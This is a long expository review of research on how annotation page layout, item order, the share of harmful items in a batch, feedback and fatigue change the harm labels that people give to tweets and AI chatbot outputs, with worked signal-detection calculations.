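The best evidence on layout and harm labels comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 people in the United States labelled hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Every layout used the same tweets and instructions, so only the arrangement of the two questions differed.

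Each annotator read a tutorial with definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five layouts, chosen at random. In the one-screen layout, the tweet came with three options (hate speech, offensive language or neither), and annotators could tick both of the first two. In the two-screen layouts, each question appeared on its own screen with the tweet. One version asked about hate speech first and the other about offensive language. In the two-pass layouts, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout, which gave about 9,000 answers to each question per layout.

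| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators gave the fewest labels of both kinds in the one-screen layout, about 78 per 100 tweets compared with 87 to 91 in the others. They labelled 33.5% of tweets hateful when they made two passes with hate speech first, compared with 26.8% on one screen. A developer who switched from one screen to that two-pass layout between two versions of a chatbot could conclude that the new version was more hateful, even if its outputs were no different.

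Some of the smaller gaps could be chance. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, differences between annotators explained 3% of the variability in labels (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*). If the same is true here, 50 tweets per person give a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.03 = 2.47, and gaps of less than about two percentage points are hard to distinguish from chance. The one-screen layout's shortage of offensive labels is larger than that. The gap in hateful labels between the two-screen layouts is only 1.4 points, although Kern and colleagues report it as clearly significant (t = 5.93). Treating every label as independent gives a t value of about 2.1, and allowing for clustering by annotator would normally lower it. Comparing the labels tweet by tweet could raise it, but probably not to 5.93.

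The tweets were also unusually hard to classify. Kern and colleagues chose many that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and only 36% had received a unanimous label. Layout probably matters less for ordinary material, most of which is plainly harmless.

The overall shares don't show whether people called the same tweets offensive or hateful in each layout. The researchers therefore compared the majority label from each layout's three annotators between layouts. Krippendorff's alpha for these comparisons ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Given how many tweets people called hateful, the hate speech figures imply that the majority label differed between two layouts for very roughly one tweet in six.

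Much of that disagreement is probably random error. Two groups of three people would disagree about some tweets even if both used the same layout, but the experiment didn't measure how often because each group used a different one. The differences between the alphas are more informative. For offensive language, the average alpha was 0.65 between the one-screen layout and the other four, and 0.72 among those four. For hate speech, the lowest average was for the two-pass layout that began with offensive language, at 0.49 with the other four, compared with 0.56 among those four.

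### Why did one screen produce fewer harm labels?

Kern and colleagues suggest two explanations and acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between them. The first is satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. Annotators needed only one tick to move on to the next tweet, and hate speech was the first option listed. Someone reading a tweet that was both hateful and offensive could tick "hate speech" and stop. With separate screens, they would have to answer both questions.

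The second explanation is distinction bias, people's tendency to exaggerate the differences between options they consider together. An annotator who sees "hate speech" and "offensive language" side by side may look only for the label that fits better, even though a tweet can be both.

The pattern of missing labels fits satisficing fairly well. If people stop after the first suitable box, the later box, offensive language, should lose the most ticks. The one-screen layout had 7.2 points fewer offensive labels than the two-screen layout that began with hate speech, but only 2.8 points fewer hateful labels.

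But distinction bias could produce the same imbalance if annotators decided that a hateful tweet was not "merely" offensive. The instructions may have encouraged this by defining offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", although they then explained that some tweets contain both. An annotator who remembered the definition better than the exception might tick only one box out of care rather than laziness.

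Reversing the order of the options would help decide between the explanations. If annotators stop after the first suitable box, listing offensive language first should produce more offensive labels and fewer hateful ones, but the order should matter much less if they are choosing the best description. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included this version. Their public dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, records how long each person spent on the task and whether they found it boring or repetitive, so researchers could also check whether hurried or bored annotators ticked both boxes less often.

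The one-screen layout also differed from the others in two ways, putting both questions on one page and replacing yes/no answers with a list of boxes. Testing a page with two separate yes/no questions would show which change mattered. This gap is important for AI work because InstructGPT's annotators used a page of that kind, where they couldn't satisfice in quite the same way by ticking one box and leaving the rest.

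It is also possible that the separate screens produced too many harm labels. People might be more likely to say yes when asked directly whether a tweet is offensive than to pick "offensive" from a list. In that case, the one-screen labels could be closer to what annotators thought.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Some designs asked about hate speech and offensive language in one request, and others asked about them separately. The labels were reliable but sensitive to the design. Language models don't get bored or try to avoid extra clicks, so design can affect labels even when the annotator isn't tired or careless. However, people and models could be responding to different features of the design.

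### When one answer leads to another question

In Eckman and colleagues' earlier experiment, at least one other layout produced fewer harm labels than the one-screen layout. They asked 1,007 people to label 20 tweets from the same collection. In the one-screen layout, annotators chose one category for each tweet: hate speech, offensive language or neither. Others first answered a yes/no question about hate speech, and only those who answered "no" went on to one about offensive language. The rest answered the offensive language question first, and only those who answered "yes" went on to the hate speech question. Half of the versions had a "don't know" option.

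Kern and colleagues report the shares of tweets labelled hateful and offensive in each format. The last column below is 100% minus those two shares, and it may include some "don't know" answers.

| Format | Hateful | Offensive but not hateful | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, choose one category | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

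The offensive column must exclude hateful tweets, because the offensive share was smaller than the hateful share when the offensive language question came first. In that order, every hateful tweet had already received a "yes" for offensive, so counting those tweets there would have made the offensive share at least as large as the hateful share.

In both two-question formats, the answer that let annotators skip the second question was more common. When the hate speech question came first, "yes" ended the task for that tweet, and the share labelled hateful was highest. When the offensive language question came first, "no" ended the task, and the share labelled neither hateful nor offensive was highest. Survey researchers have found that people sometimes give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, which Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, calls motivated misreporting. The figures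 fit this explanation but don't prove it. Another possibility is that some annotators thought of "hateful" and "offensive" as separate categories. If first asked whether a hateful tweet was offensive, they would answer "no" and never be asked whether it was hateful.

The two studies therefore don't show that asking everything on one screen generally reduces harm labels. In Eckman and colleagues' experiment, annotators could give each tweet only one final label, so they had no second box to leave blank. About as many tweets received a harm label on one screen (81.3%) as when the hate speech question came first (82.0%). In Kern and colleagues' experiment, annotators could give both labels, and the second question never depended on the first. The studies' raw percentages aren't comparable either, because Eckman and colleagues used only 20 tweets. Still, designers of safety questionnaires can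 avoid one likely source of error by making "yes" and "no" answers lead to the same amount of work.

### What classifiers learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues also tested whether the differences between layouts carry over to models trained on the labels. They trained a separate classifier on each layout's labels using BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. Each classifier learned from the same 2,250 tweets, with all three labels for each tweet rather than only the majority label. They then tested each classifier on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five layouts, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

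The table gives balanced accuracy. For hate speech, this is the average of the share of hateful tweets that the classifier labels hateful and the share of other tweets that it does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Training labels from | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 0.792 | 0.704 |
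| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The classifiers trained on one-screen labels did worst on offensive language, but this doesn't show that the one-screen labels were worse, because four-fifths of the test labels came from layouts with separate screens. Even a classifier that had learned the one-screen standard perfectly would be scored as wrong on some of those labels.

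The researchers also calculated ROC-AUC, which measures how often a classifier scores offensive tweets above other tweets, regardless of how many it flags. The one-screen classifiers again scored lowest, at 0.846 compared with 0.857 to 0.866 for the others. So flagging fewer tweets probably doesn't fully explain their lower balanced accuracy.

Kern and colleagues write that the one-screen labels produced the best classifiers for hate speech. Those classifiers did have the highest ROC-AUC, but only by 0.003, and three of the other four layouts did better on balanced accuracy.

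Classifiers trained on labels from one layout did no better on test labels from that layout than on test labels from other layouts. If the labels from each layout had reflected a different idea of hate speech, the classifiers should have done better on labels from their own layout.

The classifiers' predictions show the effect of layout more clearly, because training on thousands of labels averages out much of the random error. For offensive language, the classifiers trained on labels from the four separate-screen layouts made very similar predictions (alpha 0.86 to 0.90). They agreed less with the classifiers trained on one-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). The one-screen layout therefore seems to have systematically shifted the offensive-language labels, and the classifiers then learned that shift.

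There is no comparable split for hate speech. Alpha between the classifiers ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 for the annotators' majority labels. The one-screen classifiers agreed with the other classifiers about as well as the others agreed among themselves. Much of the disagreement about individual hateful tweets was therefore probably random.

Fatigue may also have affected the labels. Classifiers did worse at predicting offensive labels collected with the two-pass layout that asked about offensive language second. Kern and colleagues suspect that annotators were bored or tired by then, but the hate speech results show no such pattern. A later reanalysis of the same tweets tests more directly whether labels change with a tweet's position in the batch.

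These comparisons don't show which layout is right, because the experiment had no independent answer key. Kern and colleagues explicitly declined to treat the tweets' older labels as one. If every tweet has a correct label, some layouts must add more error than others. But if people's judgements depend on how they are asked, each layout measures something slightly different, and changing the layout changes what the classifier learns to predict. The researchers recommend collecting labels in several layouts and documenting each one. Using several would keep a single layout's bias from dominating the data, but harm rates from different years would be comparable only if each layout's share stayed constant.

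### More items on a page

In the tweet experiments, each screen concerned only one tweet. Survey research suggests that people miss more items when a page holds several. *Design of web questionnaires* (2009) describes an online survey with 40 questions designed to measure arousal, shown 1, 4, 10 or 40 to a screen. The number per screen had no effect on the overall arousal score. People finished sooner when a screen had several questions, but they liked the layout less, and they left more questions unanswered as the number per screen rose.

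Missed items could be a bigger problem in harm labelling, depending on how the page records labels. If a page shows ten chatbot answers with a "harmful" box beside each, an empty box could mean that the annotator judged the answer harmless or never read it, and the data would record both as harmless. If 500 of 10,000 answers were harmful and annotators overlooked 4% of answers at random, about 20 harmful answers would be labelled harmless, but agreement between annotators would barely change. Requiring a "yes" or "no" for each answer would make omissions visible, although it can't ensure that anyone has read the answer.

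The unchanged arousal score is only weak evidence that layout doesn't affect harm labels. It combines 40 answers, so changes in individual answers could cancel out. Respondents were describing themselves, which takes less reading than judging ten unfamiliar chatbot outputs.

Longer pages may also affect whether people finish. In *Grouping of Items in Mobile Web Questionnaires*, people answered 30 questions on their phones, with 5, 15 or 30 to a page. In the version where respondents couldn't choose to skip questions, almost a third fewer people gave up with 30 on a page than with 5. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that putting all the questions on one page makes people more likely to finish.

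These effects may also occur in experienced annotators. *Effects of design in web surveys*, by Toepoel, Das and Van Soest, compared regular survey participants with newcomers. The study varied the number of questions on a screen, the response categories and the layout of a five-point scale. The effects were generally similar in both groups, although the experienced respondents seemed more prone to satisficing. Professional annotators may likewise have learned which parts of a task they can rush.

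*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) varied page size in a task closer to annotation. Crowd workers read long abstracts of research papers and decided whether each study involved technology for online social interaction. Both versions of the task had 36 abstracts, with six per page in one and three per page in the other. In each version, some workers saw key passages highlighted and others saw plain text.

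Median accuracy was 67% with either page size. With plain text, the median time per abstract was 23.4 seconds on the larger pages and 31.5 seconds on the smaller ones. Page size may not explain this difference of about a quarter, because only 23% of the workers assigned to the larger pages with plain text went ahead with the task, and those who did may have been unusually quick or committed. The study's statistical tests compared highlighted text with plain text, not one page size with the other.

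The experiment is also of limited use for judging the effect of long tasks, because few workers can have done all 36 abstracts. Workers averaged about 11 judgements each with the larger pages and 9 with the smaller ones. Some would have left early because they lost interest, and the platform's accuracy checks may have removed others.

Highlighting had a clearer effect than page size. It reduced the median time per abstract by 44% on the larger pages and 34% on the smaller ones, without changing median accuracy. With highlighting, 41% of people took the task with larger pages, compared with 23% without it.

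In another experiment, Ramírez and colleagues varied the quality of the highlights. When workers sorted product reviews and only a third of the reviews had useful highlights, accuracy was significantly lower than with no highlights. A tool that highlighted slurs and weapon names in chatbot answers could cause a similar problem. It would help annotators find obvious harms quickly, but might draw their attention away from dangerous advice in ordinary language.

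*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested another kind of highlighting on summaries, most of them written by AI models. Six trained annotators first chose the best of five summaries with the interface they had used for the previous six months. They then used a new interface with clearer text, where clicking a word highlighted it throughout the article and the summaries. Average kappa was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one.

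The new interface also came with a harder task, because annotators ranked as many of the best summaries as they wanted instead of choosing one. Lack of practice may also explain part of the fall in agreement, since kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations with the new interface. All the annotators called the highlighting useful in written feedback, but one never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators felt pressure to praise the tool because they worked for the people who had built it. Annotators' opinions of a new layout may therefore be unreliable, so developers need to measure how it affects the labels.

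### Labelling a whole group with one click

In bulk labelling, software groups similar records and the annotator labels the whole group with one click. For example, the software might group 20 chatbot answers that seem to refuse to explain how to break into a car. The annotator skims a few and marks the group "harmless". If one answer begins with a refusal but then gives the instructions, 95% of the labels are correct, but the only harmful answer is marked "harmless".

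Labelling outputs in groups also means that there are fewer human decisions than labels. If one click gives all 20 records in a group the same label, the correlation within the group is 1, and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 1 = 20. Ten thousand such labels represent only 500 human decisions. How well the software sorts the records determines whether those decisions are good enough. Grouping by topic or opening words would be risky for harm labels, because a safe answer and a dangerous one can share both.

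Annotators may also trust the software too much. Beck reviews research on pre-annotation, a related method in which annotators confirm or reject a suggested label. Suggestions can save time, but they can also make people too ready to accept them. In one experiment in Beck's dissertation, annotators who reviewed labels they believed came from an AI system were less likely to correct a label if they had to supply the right value as well as flag the error. People who were more sceptical about AI reviewed the labels more accurately.

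Bulk labelling could create the same incentive if accepting a group takes one click but removing a single answer from it takes several. Designers could reduce this incentive by letting annotators remove an answer with one click. They could also show every answer in full, but reading them all would take up much of the time that bulk labelling saves.

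## How do the other items in a batch affect a label?

Annotators judge most outputs after seeing many others, even when each output appears on its own screen. The items just before an output can make it look better or worse. The overall mix of the batch, such as the share of harmful outputs, can also change what an annotator counts as harmful. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order averages out the effect of the preceding items, but not the effect of the mix, which is the same in any order.

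### The item before

An annotator who labels a mild insult just after a death threat may see the insult as harmless by comparison, which is the contrast effect described earlier. The threat could instead make the annotator judge the insult more harshly, an effect called assimilation, in which a label moves towards the previous one. The gambler's fallacy can also affect labels, regardless of what the items contain. An annotator who expects about half the items to be harmful, and has just marked four in a row as harmful, may expect the next one to be harmless.

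Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing labels from crowd workers. They measured autocorrelation, which is how closely each value in a series follows the one before it, using this model:

label = b0 + b1 × (same annotator's previous label) + b2 × (expert label) + random error

The model includes the expert label because two neighbouring items may really deserve similar labels. If annotators judge every item on its merits, b1 should be zero. It is positive if labels move towards the previous label, as in assimilation, and negative if they move away from it, which could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For true/false labels, the researchers used a version of the model in which b1 changes the odds of answering "true".

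The table shows b1 for the more accurate annotators in four tasks. The last column converts it into a change in the labels.

| Task | Items per batch | b1 | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | 20 | −0.169 | A 50% chance of "true" after a "false" becomes 46% after a "true" |
| Which of two events came first? | 10 | −0.567 | A 50% chance of "true" after a "false" becomes 36% after a "true" |
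| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | 10 | −0.01 | No clear effect |
| How much of the meaning does a translation keep? | 100 | 0.030 | The score rises by 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation on the previous score |

The effect is largest when annotators judge the order of events. Mathur and colleagues can't tell whether contrast or the gambler's fallacy caused it, but the gambler's fallacy seems more likely, because one true statement doesn't make the next look less true. The published table gives a positive b1 (0.198) for all annotators on this task, although the text calls it negative. b1 is clearly negative once the researchers exclude people who gave every item the same answer.

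Headline ratings may show no clear effect because annotators rated seven qualities of each headline, so six other ratings came between one anger score and the next. The dataset was also small.

For translations, the previous score had a small positive effect. The estimate of this effect, b1, could be too high, because an annotator who is generous for a stretch of ten translations will give neighbouring items similar scores even if no item affects the next. It could also be too low, because the "expert" score for translations was an average from at least 15 crowd workers who had all seen the items in the same order. If a bad translation lowered everyone's score for the next one, the average would include part of that effect, and the model would treat it as a true difference in quality.

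A simpler comparison suggests a larger effect. Mathur and colleagues sorted translations by whether the previous one had scored low, middling or high. Translations that followed a high score scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low score. A b1 of 0.03 would predict a gap of only about 0.07. When they averaged the scores of 15 annotators, the gap was still 0.12. Averaging should cancel out most individual moods, so moods alone probably don't explain the gap.

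Averaging didn't remove the gap because everyone who received a batch saw it in the same order, so they all judged a given translation after the same preceding translation. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each annotator. Carry-over then becomes random error, which extra labels can reduce.

The remedy matters most for labels on individual items. As with neighbours on one screen, showing the systems in random order should keep each system's average score roughly right, but scores for single translations remain biased, which is a problem for training a model on them.

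Practice may reduce carry-over. Among the better annotators, b1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of the 100 translations to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale. Among annotators whose work failed the quality checks, b1 was much higher, at about 0.19, and showed no such decline. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these annotators may not have tried hard enough to score accurately. Assessing other changes over a batch, such as growing fatigue, requires different evidence.

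### An earlier task can change a later one

Asking one question about an output can affect the answer to the next. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked two groups to score the same 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Four AI models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. One group gave only this score, while the other first checked each text for errors such as factual mistakes, repetition and harmful content.

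Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the overall score in the group that checked for errors. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed annotators to give more weight to the listed errors when they judged quality.

Priming may not explain the whole difference. In the group with the checklist, the same people marked the errors and gave the overall scores. Someone who thought a text contained a false claim would record the error and probably lower the score. The other group's scores were compared with errors that different people had marked. People disagree about errors, so the correlation would be lower for that group even without priming. A better test would compare both groups' scores with errors marked by a third group.

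The checklist had little effect on average scores. Across the five sources of text, the average was 3.65 without the checklist and 3.59 with it. In a follow-up experiment with different texts, the averages were 3.53 and 3.60. In the first experiment, however, the human-written references ranked third of five without the checklist and last with it. Hosking and colleagues report that the references scored lowest, but this is true only of the group that checked for errors. The references' average fell by only 0.12 points, so the change in rank could be due to chance.

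InstructGPT's annotators also answered yes/no questions about harm and other faults before they ranked the outputs. If those questions primed them, they may have given safety more weight in their rankings than they would have without the questions. A developer might want that effect, but should keep the questions the same when comparing rankings from different years.

The checklist study provides little evidence about harm, because annotators marked fewer than 1% of the texts as harmful. Hosking and colleagues dropped the harm question from their follow-up. Such low counts make rare harms hard to study, and annotators may also find them harder to notice.

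### Why do people miss rare harms?

An annotator can miss a harmful output because it looks much like a harmless one, or because they need a lot of evidence before they call anything harmful. Signal detection theory separates these two causes using the hit rate H, which is the share of harmful items the annotator labels harmful, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of harmless items they label harmful.

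d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d' ("d prime"), measures how well the annotator can tell harmful items from harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before saying "harmful". It is positive when they are reluctant to say it and negative when they say it readily.

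Suppose a batch has 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful, and d' is 2. The table shows what happens as the annotator becomes more reluctant to say "harmful", with no change in their ability to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed | Harmless items labelled harmful | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 32 | 1,555 | 1,587 |
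| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 62 | 655 | 717 |
| 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 166 | 16 | 182 |

Raising the criterion c from 0 to 0.5 nearly doubles the number of harmful items missed but cuts total errors by more than half. The last row shows the criterion that minimises total errors, c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d', where p is the share of harmful items. Here it is about 1.95, and an annotator using it misses 166 of the 200 harmful items. A bonus for overall accuracy would therefore reward annotators for using a criterion that misses most harmful items.

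Experiments on visual search show a shift in this direction. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. They also decided faster that no tool was there when tools were rare.

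Many later studies agree. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with rare targets (in 1% to 30% of trials) to one with targets in about half the trials. The criterion was higher when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The size of the criterion shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the researchers lacked the data to include them.

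When the right answer is nearly always "nothing there", people may miss some targets because they press that key before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people often caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. Later work suggests that hasty keypresses can't explain misses of rare targets in general, but an undo button is still a simple precaution for a labelling tool.

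A batch can contain many harmful outputs but very few of one kind. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which 78 kinds of illegal item appeared at different rates. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, although the gap is very large. An annotator who sees insults all day could similarly miss the one answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine.

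### Can harm seem more common as it becomes rarer?

Other experiments found that people apply a label more freely when examples of it become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) first tested this with coloured dots. Students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at 50% for some students and fell from 50% to 6% for others. As blue dots became rarer, the second group began to call some purplish dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue".

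Two of the studies are closer to harm labelling. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge more of the neutral faces as threatening. In the other, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%. Those students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

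The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the change was sudden. It also appeared when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent. The money may have helped a little, because the effect was about 30% smaller on the study's scale than with no special instructions. Asking for consistency without paying didn't help. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and students called fewer dots blue.

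Levari and colleagues didn't calculate d' or c, because there is no objectively correct point at which purple becomes blue or a proposal becomes unethical. Many harm labels also lack an objectively correct cutoff. If annotators mark more borderline jokes as hateful in a mostly harmless batch, their standard has changed, but someone would have to decide which standard was right before calling the new labels errors.

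Researchers have since reported the same kind of shift elsewhere. For example, Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, describes an experiment in which showing people mostly thin bodies changed what they considered a normal weight for women. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, ask whether the effect is universal or depends on context, which remains an open question.

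### Why do the two findings disagree?

The people searching for tools became less willing to report a target when it was rare, while Levari's students became more willing. Feedback explains much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online, with and without telling people whether each answer was correct. When the share of blue dots fell suddenly from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same.

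Lyu and colleagues suggest that annotators notice different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, they know only how often they have said "harmful". If they say it less and less, they may suspect that they have become too strict about what counts, and start to include borderline cases. With feedback, they also see their mistakes. In the example above, 1,555 of the 1,587 errors at c = 0 are false alarms, so almost every correction would be for calling something harmful when it wasn't. Annotators would then become more reluctant to call things harmful.

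Feedback can continue to affect people's judgments after it stops. In a second experiment, people sorted shapes as rounded or bumpy. When rounded shapes became rare, people who started without feedback widened their idea of a rounded shape, but those who had just finished a round with feedback did not. Annotators who receive corrections during training may therefore remain cautious after the corrections stop.

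Results are less clear-cut in more realistic tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became more cautious about rare cancer cells when they had feedback, but neither changed clearly without it, according to a summary by Caruso and colleagues. Fingerprint examiners showed the same pattern in another study. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, which used images of skin lesions, people without feedback widened their idea of a target, but only slightly. So without feedback, the caution often disappears but the opposite shift does not occur.

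The kind of task also matters. In visual search, people can miss a target by giving up too early, but a single dot in the middle of a screen needs no searching. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the shift towards caution larger in search tasks, by about one standard deviation. But task type can't be the whole explanation, since both effects can occur when people judge one item at a time.

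Labelling AI outputs can involve either kind of task. Finding one dangerous instruction in a 600-word answer is a search, while deciding whether a short joke is hateful depends on the annotator's threshold for hatefulness. In a batch with few harmful outputs, the same annotator could miss hidden dangers and label acceptable jokes as hateful. The overall harm rate might then look about right even though many individual labels were wrong.

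### Enriched batches and ordinary traffic

Developers often add harmful outputs to a batch, because annotators would otherwise spend most of their time on harmless ones. This is called enrichment. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. Two of the researchers labelled 14,000 tweets addressed to public figures, and a third reviewed their decisions. They found only 50 tweets that were hateful towards women. They kept all 50 and added 90 others for crowd workers to label, which raised the share of hateful tweets from 0.4% to 36%. In 15 tweets drawn at random from the smaller set, a person would see about five hateful ones. Drawing from the original 14,000, they would see about one hateful tweet in every 19 batches of that size.

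All the crowd workers labelled tweets from the enriched set, so we can't tell from this study whether the enrichment changed their labels. Kern and colleagues' annotators also saw a high share of hateful tweets, since they labelled 27% to 34% of their tweets as hateful. These results may not apply to a moderator who sees one hateful post a day.

Breast cancer screening is a closer comparison. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers mixed 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed a smaller share. The mix of cases may not be the only reason, because the later session was also a test with no patients waiting for results. Even so, the study suggests that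 an annotator's accuracy on a test with a high share of harmful outputs may overstate how much harm they would catch in ordinary traffic.

None of these prevalence experiments used harm labels on AI outputs, so it is uncertain which way those labels would shift, if at all. Annotators who regularly receive corrections may miss more harm in ordinary traffic than in batches enriched with harmful outputs. Those who receive none may label more borderline outputs as harmful in ordinary traffic, or may label them the same way in both.

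Even a small shift in the criterion could distort a comparison over time. Suppose a developer improves a chatbot so that the share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 2%, and annotators have a d' of 2. If c stayed at 0, they would label 22.7% of answers harmful before the change and 17.2% after it. But if they widened their idea of harm as it became rarer, and c fell to −0.25, they would label 24.0% harmful after the change. The chatbot would appear slightly worse even though it had become less harmful. If c rose to 0.5 instead, they would label 7.9% harmful, and the improvement would look larger than with a steady criterion.

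Developers can correct for this if they know the annotators' hit and false-alarm rates:

true share of harmful items = (share labelled harmful − F) / (H − F)

H and F must be measured on a batch with the same mix of items. In the example where c fell to −0.25, H is 89.4% and F is 22.7%, and the formula correctly gives 2%. If the developer had measured H and F earlier, when c was 0, the formula would give about 12%.

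To measure these rates in ordinary traffic, the developer has to add gold items, which are outputs whose correct labels are already known. Gold items also change the mix, but only slightly if there are few of them. Adding 100 known harmful outputs to 10,000 ordinary ones, of which 200 are harmful, raises the harmful share from 2% to about 3%. The developer also needs many known harmless outputs. When harm is rare, most of the outputs that annotators label harmful are false alarms, so an error of one percentage point in F changes the estimate by about 1.5 points.

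Items with known labels might also help annotators keep a steady criterion. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding some to radiologists' normal work and giving immediate feedback on them, although they note that the effects of such occasional feedback are unknown. They also discuss starting with a short block that contains many targets and includes feedback. Caruso and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, such blocks made people more willing to report a target, and that this lasted into later blocks where targets were rare.

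Practice on known cases may not help with every kind of harm. In one experiment, people searching for rare letters missed fewer of them when researchers scattered known cases with feedback through the task. When people had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared among the known cases. Gold items that are mostly obvious slurs may therefore do little to help annotators spot bad medical advice.

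## Do labels get worse as a batch or a working session goes on?

Annotators change as they work, whatever the mix and order of the items. Practice can make them quicker and more accurate, while fatigue or boredom can make them careless. Even an alert annotator may gradually change their mind about what counts as harmful.

Fatigue, a temporary decline in physical or mental condition, tends to slow people down, while boredom is more likely to make them hurry. A bored annotator may settle for a good-enough answer (satisficing) or keep choosing the same answer whatever the question (straightlining). Beck notes that survey researchers know straightlining and excessive speed well, but that few people have studied them in annotation.

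| Process | Speed | Agreement between annotators | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Faster, then steady | Rises | Moves towards the correct share |
| Fatigue | Slower or more uneven | Falls | Moves towards the answer that takes less effort |
| Boredom | Faster | Falls | Moves towards one favoured answer, with long runs of it |
| Shifting standard | Little change | Falls if annotators shift apart, but not if they shift together | Rises or falls |

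Several of these processes can happen at once, and one can hide another. An annotator who gets faster may have learned the task or stopped reading. If half the annotators improve and half get bored, average agreement could stay level.

The share of answers labelled harmful can also fall whether accuracy is improving or getting worse. Suppose an annotator judges 100 chatbot answers in the morning, of which 20 are harmful. They label 18 of those 20 harmful, along with 12 harmless ones, which makes 30 harm labels and 14 errors. In the afternoon, they judge another 100 answers, again with 20 harmful, and give only 22 harm labels. If 18 of the 22 are correct, errors have fallen to 6, and the annotator has probably learned. If only 12 are correct, errors have risen to 18.

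### A decline over fifty tweets

The most direct evidence on harm labels comes from *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed the tweet experiment with five screen layouts. Each annotator in that experiment labelled up to 50 tweets. In a straight-line fit of the labels against position in the batch, annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

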